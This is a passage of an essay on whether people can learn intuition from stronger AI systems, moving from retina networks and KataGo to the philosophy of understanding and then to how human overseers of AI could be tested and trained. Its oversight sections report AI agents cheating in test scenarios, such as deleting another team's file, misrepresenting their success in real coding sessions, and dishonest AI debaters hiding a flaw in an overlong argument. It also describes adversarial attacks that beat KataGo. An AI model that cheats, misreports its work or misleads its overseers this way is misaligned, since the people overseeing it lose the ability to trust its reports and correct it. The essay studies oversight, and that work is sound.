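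Delavari and colleagues then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or than 31 people without their expertise. Training raised their scores by 2.63 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, but it doesn't by itself show how accurate they became. If nearly everyone starts close to 50%, even a moderate gain in accuracy will look large by this measure.

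The result shows that experts can learn something from a network that none of them knew before. But the ophthalmologists learned from a description, as Biederman and Shiffrar's novices did when they read about the shape of the bead, so the study doesn't show that feedback alone can pass on a network's intuition. The perceptual learning modules for skin tissue don't show this either, because people had already decided which images showed disease.

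Researchers who describe what a network has learned can easily get it wrong. Only five of the 14 differences passed both rounds of testing, although all of them had seemed plausible to people looking at the network's visualisations. The testing showed that those five are real features of the eyes in the photographs, but not that the network relied on them, or that it relied on nothing else. That hardly matters to an ophthalmologist who only wants to classify eyes, but someone who wants to predict the network's mistakes would need to know what it relied on.

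### Learning the system's mistakes

A person who learns from a stronger system may also learn its errors. Brandon Hill and colleagues demonstrated one kind of error in 2024 by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee cannot reveal. The area under the curve was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would score 0.5. The networks had found shortcuts in the images, such as traces of differences between clinics, whose patients also had different diets. Adjusting for one or two of these differences did not remove the effect.

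A doctor who practised on these X-rays until she could match the network's answers might sincerely feel that some knees looked like beer drinkers' knees, when she had really learned to recognise a clinic's equipment. Testing her on new X-rays from the same clinics would not reveal the problem. She would be more likely to discover it if someone described what the network responded to, because she could see at once that it had nothing to do with knees. Testing her on X-rays from a different clinic would also help.

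Go programs can also lose to moves that even a mediocre human player could counter. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes how researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained a program to defeat KataGo with such moves. The first version of the attack caused KataGo to prematurely treat the game as won. Go players objected that this exploited a technicality in the scoring rules.

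In a later, more convincing version of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. This attack beat KataGo more than 97% of the time, even though the attacking program was poor at ordinary Go. Human experts could learn the method and win without a computer's help.

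A student who had accepted all of KataGo's judgements would have believed that those rings were safe, and a test that scored her by agreement with KataGo would have marked this as correct. Comparing KataGo with other strong Go programs might not have exposed the mistake, because the attack worked against them too. People could easily understand the attack, though, perhaps because they had learned from teachers who did not make the same mistake as KataGo.

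Morse says that KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, and that the best-known attack no longer works. He is sure that other weaknesses remain, including some that people would find hard to understand. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs in 2024, and their results support that view. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same idea. Morse says that Shin's wins in 2026 did not depend on any such trick.

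Outside these special positions, people can sometimes tell when KataGo is wrong. In commentaries on his own games, Shin has occasionally said that he believes a move KataGo recommends is a mistake. Morse thinks it isn't very hard for someone who knows what he is doing to find errors in KataGo's advice.

But people can also wrongly believe that KataGo has made a mistake. Morse thought that KataGo, in a game against itself, had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the records and found that KataGo's analysis had included the move all along. KataGo had allowed the move because it rated the alternatives as even less likely to avoid a narrow loss. To learn how far to trust a strong player's objections, someone would have to collect many of them and have a more reliable judge check each one, such as KataGo with much more time to analyze the position.

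### An experiment to compare the two routes

No experiment seems to have compared learning from a stronger system's examples with learning from a description of what it has found. The chess study used examples and the retina study used descriptions, but their tasks and participants were too different for a comparison of their results to mean much.

Retinal photographs would be a good subject for such an experiment, because ophthalmologists start at chance and a patient's records settle the answer without relying on the network. Researchers could randomly assign ophthalmologists to four groups that trained for the same length of time:

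| Group | What they would get |
|---|---|
| Words | A description of the features, with a few illustrations |
| Examples | Photographs chosen by the network as especially clear cases, with feedback after each answer |
| Both | The description first, then the examples with feedback |
| Control | Ordinary photographs chosen at random, with feedback after each answer |

The control group would show whether the network's choice of examples adds anything to ordinary practice. Everyone would take one test before training and another after, with half of each group taking the two tests in the opposite order. This would keep an easier second test from being mistaken for learning, a possibility the chess study could not rule out.

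The second test should include photographs from another hospital, to catch shortcuts like those in the knee X-rays, and photographs that the network gets wrong. If people made the same mistakes as the network, they would have learned to imitate it, but if they answered correctly, they would have learned something about eyes that could help them correct it. A third test some weeks later would show whether the skill lasted, since the volunteers who practised on mammograms had lost most of theirs within a week.

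The experiment would need far more people than either study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require 16/0.25, or 64 people in each group and 256 across four groups. Delavari's 26 ophthalmologists were enough to show a very large improvement over chance, but two good training methods would probably differ by much less. There are too few leading grandmasters for this experiment, so researchers would have to use weaker chess players or a task that many people can do.

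If the group that learned from examples did about as well as the group that read the description, but could not say what they were looking for, that would be good evidence that people can acquire a machine's intuition without anyone putting it into words. If the examples group did no better than the control group, trainers would make better use of their time by finding out what the system responds to and describing it. The researchers should ask everyone what they based each answer on, because some people in the examples group would probably work out the features for themselves.

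## Whether reliable intuition counts as understanding

An ophthalmologist who had learned from a network's examples might correctly sort photographs of eyes into male and female without knowing what she was responding to. She may know which eyes are male and still understand nothing about the difference. Philosophers have written about such people for decades, at first mostly to work out what knowledge is.

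### Reliability as a substitute for reasons

Philosophers had generally agreed that knowledge requires a justified true belief. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Under this view, called reliabilism, the person doesn't have to be able to defend the belief or know that the process is reliable.

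Goldman's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) presents it, starts from how beliefs are caused. Suppose Arthur has good grounds for two claims that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he wants it to be true. His belief isn't justified, because his good grounds didn't cause it. Wishful thinking goes wrong more often than eyesight and memory, so Goldman made reliability the test for justification. He left the required success rate vague, though it must be well above half.

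On this view, a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram and Kahneman's impression of an officer candidate differ in status, however similar they feel, because only the radiologist's is much more accurate than chance. Goldman listed hunches among the unreliable processes, but a reliabilist can make an exception for any kind of hunch with a good enough record.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought Norman was irresponsible to hold this belief, and so denied that it was justified.

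Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013) describes a bet that BonJour used to support this. Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If he had to bet on one of the two beliefs, the rational choice would be the one about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance is never wrong. But BonJour granted that an observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. That observer should bet on Norman's belief about the President. The example therefore shows that reliability alone doesn't give Norman a reason to trust himself, but not that other people should ignore him.

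The philosopher Robert Fogelin replied that we are all in Norman's position when it comes to our own bodies. Receptors in the muscles and joints tell us where our limbs are, but most people have never heard of them, and many believe there are only five senses. Yet nobody thinks it irresponsible to believe that one's legs are slightly apart. This is a good objection to the demand that people know where their beliefs come from. However, most of us have looked down thousands of times and found our legs where we thought they were, while Norman has never checked his beliefs.

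Another reply is that people react to the word "clairvoyance" because Norman's way of forming beliefs resembles several they already consider disreputable. This may explain the reaction to Norman, but it explains less about Mr Truetemp, whom Keith Lehrer invented in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Truetemp's head, which give him accurate thoughts about the temperature. These thoughts puzzle him only slightly, and he never checks them. When he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, Lehrer says Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

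*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp lacks a skill. An archer becomes skilled through instruction and long practice, and Truetemp has had neither. He also lacks curiosity and care about his beliefs, though the surgeon is to blame for that. On this account, the experts in hospitals and hatcheries have much more of what Truetemp lacks, since they have trained for years and often check doubtful cases.

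I doubt that practice itself makes the difference. Suppose the surgeon could copy a chick sexer's trained eye into a novice. Until she tested it, she would have no more reason to trust it than Truetemp has to trust his thoughts about the temperature. If she then sorted a thousand chicks and learned that 990 were right, she would have as much reason to trust her eye as a practised sexer with the same score. Practice matters to the person relying on a skill mainly because it usually gives her evidence of how good she is.

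### The chick sexer who has no reasons

Robert Brandom made the chick sexer a standard example in a 1998 paper on reliabilism. In the story he had heard, sexers don't know how they tell the chicks apart. They believe they do it by sight but actually do it by smell. Real sexers look for the bead, so Brandom's sexer is a thought experiment.

Brandom accepts that such a sexer can know a chick is male without being able to give a reason. But he argues that anyone who says she knows must be willing to infer "it is male" from "she says it is male", and is therefore using her reliability as a reason. So there is still a reason for the belief, but somebody other than the expert has it, as the hatchery owner does when he pays by results.

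Brandom also denies that everyone could make every judgement the way this sexer does. A parrot might learn to squawk "red" at red things and hardly ever be wrong, but it doesn't know that they are red, because it can't draw any conclusion from what it says. The sexer can conclude that a chick she judges male will never lay an egg. Although she can't reach her judgement by reasoning, it counts as knowledge partly because she can draw conclusions from it.

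Brandom's other objection is that reliability depends on the area over which it is measured. Suppose a man is looking at a real barn in a county where nearly all the others are painted fronts. His eye for barns is unreliable in that county, but it may be reliable across the state, where most barns are real. Brandom argues that nothing in the facts makes either area the right one, so there is no stable answer to whether the man knows he is seeing a barn. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, argues that this problem doesn't undermine an account that uses conditional probabilities to define when a belief tracks the truth.

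A hospital faces a milder version of the problem. A nurse may judge 90% of babies correctly overall but only 60% of very premature ones. The hospital can use the second figure when a baby is very premature, without deciding which one is her true reliability. But it faces the same difficulty again when a case belongs to a group too small to have a record.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa's distinction between two grades of knowledge clarifies much of this disagreement. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is true because of her competence, just as an archer's arrow can hit the target because of her skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. She has reflective knowledge when she also has a well-founded view of that competence. Sosa later compared reflective knowledge to an archer's skill at choosing which shots to take.

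Someone who thinks Norman knows where the President is can call this animal knowledge and still agree with BonJour that Norman has no reflective knowledge. A real chick sexer has both kinds. She can't always say what she saw, but she has had enough feedback on her judgements to know when to hesitate. Reflective knowledge requires evidence that her judgements are good, which can come from her track record or from an explanation of how she makes them.

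### What understanding adds to knowledge

In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a child whose house has burned down learns from a fire officer that faulty wiring caused the fire. She now knows why the house burned down, but if she has no idea how wiring could start a fire, most people would say she doesn't understand why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a common view that understanding requires more intellectual sophistication than knowledge.

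Alison Hills tried to say what the child lacks. Suppose q is the reason why p. On her account, someone who understands why p can:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in her own words
- conclude from q that p, or probably p
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the facts differ somewhat from q
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give the right explanation in a similar case.

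The child can repeat "because of the wiring", but she couldn't say whether the house would have been safe with the power off. Four of the six abilities involve giving or following explanations, and the other two only require the person to reach the right conclusion.

Stephen Grimm and Linda Zagzebski put less weight on words. For Grimm, understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. As Morita notes, this knowledge requires what philosophers call grasping, which is more than accepting a true sentence. Roughly, a person who grasps a cause can see how changing it would change the effect. Zagzebski thinks that understanding involves seeing how the parts of something relate to one another and to the whole, and that people often gain it by mastering a craft. She also holds that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. That may be true, but it doesn't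 help an outsider, because the people who thought they understood zips and toilets felt the same awareness until they had to explain them.

Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes, and looked for other ways to get them. One of his examples is Mars, which sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky because the Earth is overtaking it. A person can see how this works by watching the planets move in a planetarium, but may not be able to put what she has seen into words. Lipton thought an explanation must be something people can state, so he concluded that she understands without one.

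In another example, Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fell faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction shows that bodies must fall at the same rate whatever they weigh, but it doesn't explain why.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, rejects Lipton's conclusion, at least for science. He argues that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Lipton and Strevens disagree more about Galileo's stones than about the planetarium. If a person can grasp an explanation in the form of a moving picture, then the planetarium visitor has grasped one, and the two disagree there mainly about what to call it.

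### Two experts who cannot explain themselves

Suppose Ruth and Maya both judge whether wooden footbridges will hold a given load. Neither can say how she does it, and both have been right about every finished bridge they have seen.

The bridges come from two workshops, one that builds well and one that builds badly. Without realising it, Ruth responds to the style of the joints, which differs between the workshops. She has no idea what would happen if a brace were missing or the load stood at one end. Maya can answer such questions. She can also add the one brace that saves a bridge that would otherwise fail, although she can't say why the brace belongs there.

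As long as all the bridges come from these workshops, a reliabilist can say that both women know which ones will hold. The accounts of understanding separate them:

| Account | Does Ruth understand why a bridge holds? | Does Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| Hills | No | In part. She draws the right conclusions but can't give explanations |
| Grimm and Zagzebski | No | Yes, since she grasps how the strength of the bridge depends on its parts |
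| Lipton | No, since she has no knowledge of the causes | Yes |
| Strevens | No | Only if she can grasp an explanation that she can't state |

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt would probably be stricter with Maya. According to the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he thinks scientific understanding requires both an explanation based on a theory and the skill to use that theory, for example to predict roughly what will happen without calculating. Maya has something like the skill but no theory.

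Ruth does not count as understanding on any of these accounts, despite her perfect record. The accounts differ about Maya only because some also require her to explain her judgments in words or to have a theory. Whether an intuition is a serious candidate for understanding therefore depends on whether it also works in altered cases.

### Testing an intuition on altered cases

An examiner can test for understanding without asking the expert to explain anything. The examiner takes cases the expert has judged correctly, changes something in each, and asks for a new judgement before anyone knows the outcome.

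The examiner should make two kinds of changes. Suppose he starts with 100 bridges. In 50 of them he moves a brace, which reverses the outcome but leaves the joints alone. In the other 50 he copies the rival workshop's joints, which changes how the bridge looks but not what it can hold. Ruth keeps her old answers for the first 50 and changes them for the second 50, so she goes from being right about all 100 bridges to being wrong about all 100. An expert who ignored the changes and repeated her first answers would get 50 right, so a high score requires noticing which changes matter.

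The mix is important. If only ten of the 100 changes reversed the outcome, an expert who ignored them all would score 90%.

Birdwatchers have taken a test like this by accident. Horsey describes how they learn to recognise a distant bird by its "jizz", an overall look that they can't break down into features. A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail. Their intuition had been responding to how the species normally looks, and the missing tail had changed that look. But they had noticed that something was odd, and birdwatchers generally want to confirm an identification by jizz in some other way.

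The story also shows why the examiner must score answers against the facts, not the expert's usual cues. A chick's bead indicates its sex but doesn't determine it. If somebody pressed a male's bead flat, a sexer who relied only on its shape would call the chick female, while one who understood how the bead relates to sex would say it was still male. Reliable cues are enough for knowledge in ordinary cases, but understanding why something is true requires some grasp of what makes it true.

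Maya may simply remember what happened to the many damaged and repaired bridges she has seen. The sugar factory managers seem to have worked this way. The examiner can test this explanation by combining changes. For example, a bridge might survive losing either of two braces, but not both. If Maya has only seen bridges with one brace missing, and still predicts that this bridge will fall when both are gone, she can't be relying on memory of a similar case. No set of tests can rule out memory completely, but it becomes a less plausible explanation with each new kind of change whose effect she predicts correctly.

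Some professional intuition would probably do well on altered cases. Klein's fire commanders imagined carrying out an action and looked for what would go wrong, which is a way of judging an altered case. The radiologists who sensed cancer from a half-second glimpse might do badly, since they couldn't say where the abnormality was. Nobody seems to have tested either group on altered cases.

### Understanding with the help of an opaque model

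Philosophers have also asked whether scientists can gain understanding from neural networks that nobody can follow. Emily Sullivan has argued that a model's opacity doesn't by itself prevent this. That depends more on how much evidence connects the patterns in the model to the thing it is about. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if they can't trace its calculations. By the same argument, the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays don't add to anyone's understanding of knees.

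If Sullivan is right, not knowing how Maya's brain works is no reason to deny that she understands bridges. The argument doesn't help Ruth, because the joints she responds to don't affect how much a bridge can hold.

The altered-cases test can also show whether someone who has studied a network understands the disease or only the network, as long as the examiner checks her predictions against both the correct answers and the network's answers.

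### What a silent expert still cannot do

Philosophers who tie understanding to explanation would say that Maya lacks something even with a perfect score, because she can't justify her judgement to anyone else. If another expert with an equally good record disagrees with her about whether the bridge will hold, they can only repeat their verdicts. If Maya is wrong, nobody can identify the step where she made the mistake. An apprentice can watch her work but can't ask her to correct a mistaken idea. The law often requires stated reasons, for similar purposes.

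An expert who can't explain her intuition can still demonstrate it. She can predict that a bridge will fall if a certain brace is removed, and if it does, she has given another expert some evidence. A series of such demonstrations could persuade him that the brace matters, and he might then work out the principle himself. But this only works when they can change the case and see what happens. A doctor can't change a patient's history, and nobody should remove supports from a crowded bridge to test a judgement.

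Maya's defenders can reply that explaining is a separate skill, and that people who understand something are often bad at teaching it. I think this is right about her own understanding, but everyone else still loses something. They can establish that she understands bridges and have good reason to follow her advice without understanding for themselves why the bridge will hold.

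## What trained intuition could and could not do for oversight of AI

Anyone who relies on Maya's judgement of a footbridge relies on her record, because she can't give reasons. Courts rely on fingerprint examiners in a similar way. An examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark a finger leaves at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. He can point to features the prints share, but examiners have no agreed rule for how many are enough. A company could likewise treat an overseer of AI as an instrument with measured error rates.

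### How researchers tested fingerprint examiners

In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. The identification was wrong, and an FBI committee then recommended testing examiners' accuracy, which nobody had done on a large scale in a century of fingerprinting. Such a test is called a black-box study, which the US Office of Justice Programs describes as measuring accuracy without considering how examiners reach their conclusions.

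In the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched a database of 58 million people for prints that looked very similar.

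In the test, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers (0.1%). They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and most didn't seem to know that they made this kind of mistake. 85% of them made it at least once in the test, but 65% had said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training. Examiners with more years of experience were no more accurate.

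A second opinion from a colleague who didn't know the first answer would probably have caught all six false matches, because no two examiners made the same one. Two examiners would both have wrongly ruled out a match in only about 0.85% of cases. That is more often than if their mistakes had been unrelated, because some pairs of prints misled many people.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) made black-box studies its standard in 2016. It argued that only measured error rates can show that a method based on human judgement works, and that experience, certification and professional consensus can't replace them. It accepted fingerprint analysis by this standard and rejected bite-mark analysis.

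PCAST also put the rate of false matches higher than 0.1%. It left out comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive, since prosecutors rarely take those to court. In its extreme example, a method that gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tries appears to have an error rate of 1%, even though every conclusion it reached was wrong. With inconclusive results left out, the 2011 study's rate was 1 in 604, and allowing for chance it could have been as high as 1 in 306. In a study by another crime laboratory, the rate was 1 in 24 and could have been as high as 1 in 18.

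The FBI called PCAST's report "erroneous" and "overbroad", according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). But the studies may overstate examiners' accuracy. Most examiners in the 2011 study had volunteered, and all knew they were taking a test. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, adds that raw error rates aren't a fair way to rank examiners who received different prints, because some sets were harder than others.

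The newest large study used a bigger database, which can supply even closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners, giving each 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching ones. The examiners did not know this proportion, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The examiners declared a match in 0.2% of their responses to non-matching pairs, or roughly 23 times, and one person made most of these errors. The average error rate for a group of AI overseers could likewise hide one person who should not be doing the job.

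### What a flag is worth

Suppose a test shows that an overseer flags 90% of an AI system's bad outputs and 5% of its good ones. The share of her flags that are correct also depends on b, the share of all outputs that are bad:

share of flags that are correct = 0.90b / (0.90b + 0.05(1 − b))

The value of b varies widely between AI systems. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, though it notes that the margins of error are wide.

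Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, so an overseer might see a different rate in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. The table shows what the same overseer would achieve with 10,000 outputs at different rates:

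| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 72 | 496 | 13% | 0.08% |
| 2% (real coding sessions) | 180 | 490 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 720 | 460 | 61% | 0.9% |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 5,652 | 186 | 97% | 15% |

In the top row, most of her flags are false, but she has reduced 10,000 outputs to 568 that need a closer look and let through only eight bad ones. In the bottom row, her flags are nearly always right, yet about one in seven of the outputs she accepts is bad. Her skill is the same in both rows, but a manager who judged her only by the share of her flags that were correct would think she was terrible at overseeing the best model and excellent at overseeing the worst.

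A second overseer with the same error rates could recheck the 568 flags in the top row. If her mistakes were unrelated to the first overseer's, she would confirm about 65 of the 72 correct flags and 25 of the 496 false ones, so 72% of the confirmed flags would be correct. But if both had learned from the same examples and responded to the same misleading features, her recheck might add almost nothing.

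### How many trials it takes

It takes a lot of testing to establish that an overseer rarely makes mistakes. Suppose she misses 1% of bad outputs. The chance that she catches all of n bad outputs in a row is 0.99ⁿ, and this drops below 5% only when n reaches 299:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A reviewer has to catch about 300 bad outputs without a miss before anyone can say with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 1%. According to PCAST, an examiner who makes no errors in 100 trials could still have an error rate of about 3%, and one who makes none in 25 could have a rate of about 1 in 9.

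Even a very good overseer would probably fail this test. If she misses one bad output in 200 on average, she has only a 22% chance of catching 300 in a row. Allowing one miss would raise the number of bad outputs needed from 300 to about 470.

The 300 trials must all be bad outputs, because good ones can't show what she misses. If only 0.8% of a system's outputs are bad, someone would have to examine about 37,500 to find 300 bad ones. Someone also has to know which ones are bad. And if the 300 repeat the same few mistakes, we learn little from the test about whether she would catch other kinds.

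### Where feedback could come from

Skilled intuition needs valid cues and a chance to learn them, so an overseer has to find out which of her judgements were wrong. That is difficult when the system she oversees is better at the task than anyone who could correct her. There are three main ways around this.

Later outcomes can show whether an overseer judged some outputs correctly. For example, people can check whether a forecast came true or whether a new material conducts electricity. The overseer should record her judgement beforehand, and people should try out a random sample of the outputs she rejected, where this is safe. Otherwise, like a college admissions officer, she will never learn how the ones she turned away would have done. But outcomes can take years, and luck affects them. They can also fail to reveal faults, since a program with a secret weakness may work perfectly until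 somebody exploits it.

An overseer could train her intuition on tasks that a computer can check. She could read a mathematical argument written for people, judge whether it is right, and then see whether a proof checker accepts the formal version. She could do the same with computer programs that have thorough hidden tests. She would get hundreds of quick, reliable answers, even about arguments that no person could have produced. But these tasks need her oversight least, because a computer can already check them.

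Someone can test an overseer by planting a mistake in a good output and seeing whether she notices it. Airport security software already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener whether she spotted them. Forensic laboratories find it harder. Ulery and colleagues thought that an ideal study would test examiners without their knowledge, but that planting tests among physical evidence might be too complicated. The advisory board of the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences warned that such a system would create a harmful backlog of cases without more money and staff. Overseers of AI mostly work on a screen, so planting errors should be much easier, though somebody still has to write convincing ones.

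Planted errors are also the best way to get the 300 bad outputs that the test requires, but they may be easier to spot than the errors a system makes itself, especially if people wrote them. Using real errors that people have already found doesn't solve this problem, because the test set then leaves out any that nobody noticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much its automated monitor missed, and warned that its figures for cheating were therefore lower bounds. Its estimate of missed cheating is likely to be too low. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software reported, but this doesn't show how many cases the software missed.

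Some evidence suggests that practice on planted errors helps with finding natural ones, though it comes from training a model rather than people. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert subtle bugs into code and trained a model to criticise the altered code. When the model reviewed code containing errors that another model had made naturally, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

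### Whether the skill would transfer

An overseer who has learned to sense bad proofs may be no better at sensing bad research plans. Kahneman and Klein expected skill to be uneven even within one profession, and the pigeons that learned to judge tissue under the microscope did very poorly at judging lumps in mammograms. Chess and Go players may have learned from stronger programs, but nobody has shown that this made them better at anything else.

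Researchers could test whether intuition transfers from one field to another by training overseers on mathematics and programming, then testing them on chemistry problems that are too hard for them but that specialists can settle. A control group would spend the same time reading about how AI systems fail. If the trained group did no better than the control group on chemistry, a company would have little reason to trust its overseers on questions that nobody can settle. A good result would be encouraging but inconclusive, because questions that specialists can settle may differ from those they can't.

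New models cause a similar problem. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 alone, three of them from Google and two from OpenAI. If a company replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon, the share of correct flags would fall from 97% to 61%, as the table above shows, even if its overseer was just as good at spotting the new model's mistakes. She might well be worse, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes she learned to recognise and may make others she has never seen.

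Retesting her each time would be slow. At ten minutes per output, she would need 50 hours to review 300 planted errors, plus time to review the good outputs needed to measure her false alarms. Several overseers could share the work, but the test would then measure only their average, and the fingerprint study shows how much one bad examiner can matter. A company could save time by retesting her on a smaller set and repeating the full test only if her score fell noticeably.

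### An eye for AI writing

People can learn to recognise AI-written text, which is the best evidence so far that exposure to AI trains any skill at judging its output. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI, and say which were which. People who rarely used language models did little better than chance. But the majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles or told the model to write more like a person.

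The five could also explain much of what they noticed, so their intuition was only partly unexplained. They mentioned words that AI overuses and more general qualities such as formality and lack of originality.

Five people are too few to show how common the skill is, and people who use AI a lot may have been sharper readers to begin with. Jiří Milička and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2025 by randomly assigning 255 Czech speakers to get feedback or not. Each participant saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by AI, and tried to tell which was which. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

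In an earlier study from 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained people could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing, and that brief training with instructions or examples raised their accuracy to 55% at most. Russell's readers had spent far more time with AI, which probably helps more than a short lesson.

Skill at recognizing AI writing is of limited use for oversight. A model's right and wrong answers usually have the same style, so a reader can be certain that AI wrote a report but have no idea whether its conclusion is true. Developers can also change a model's style without making its answers any better or worse. The main lesson for oversight from these studies is that people need feedback, since those who never got any were confidently wrong.

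### Losing skill by relying on AI

An overseer's skill may also fade if AI does most of the work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI in some colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089).

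Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the doctors had become less attentive when they worked without AI. But this was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Unless the AI made detection worse, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time. Loss of skill plausibly explains part of the drop, but the study can't show how much.

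Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that AI can keep people from gaining a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school students practising mathematics, some of whom were given GPT-4. Those with access solved more practice problems, but when they lost it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

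This last result matters most for oversight, because overseers have to find errors in code. Most of today's overseers learned their field by working in it before AI could do the work. Their successors may have to deliberately practise without AI, which would reduce their output somewhat. A company could plant errors to test whether an overseer's skill is fading, but a small decline is hard to detect. The company would need about 200 planted errors before the decline and another 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that an overseer had gone from catching 90% of bad outputs to catching 80%.

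### Asking for arguments that people can check

A company could ask the AI system for arguments that people can check, rather than train people's intuition. A checked argument supports one particular answer, while an overseer's record only shows how often she is right on average. Checking an argument doesn't require 300 trials, and it still works when the model changes, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. It also makes it harder for a model that has become persuasive through training on human approval to mislead people, as long as they really check the steps.

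Akbir Khan and colleagues tested one way for people to oversee AI in 2024. Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They didn't need any special intuition about AI, but the task was unusually favourable because a short quotation could often settle the question.

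Longer arguments are harder to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater built an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent who knew it was wrong could not find the flawed step. Judges then had no good way to tell such an argument from a sound one. For some questions, such as whether a ten-year research strategy is wise, there may be no argument in which a person could check every step.

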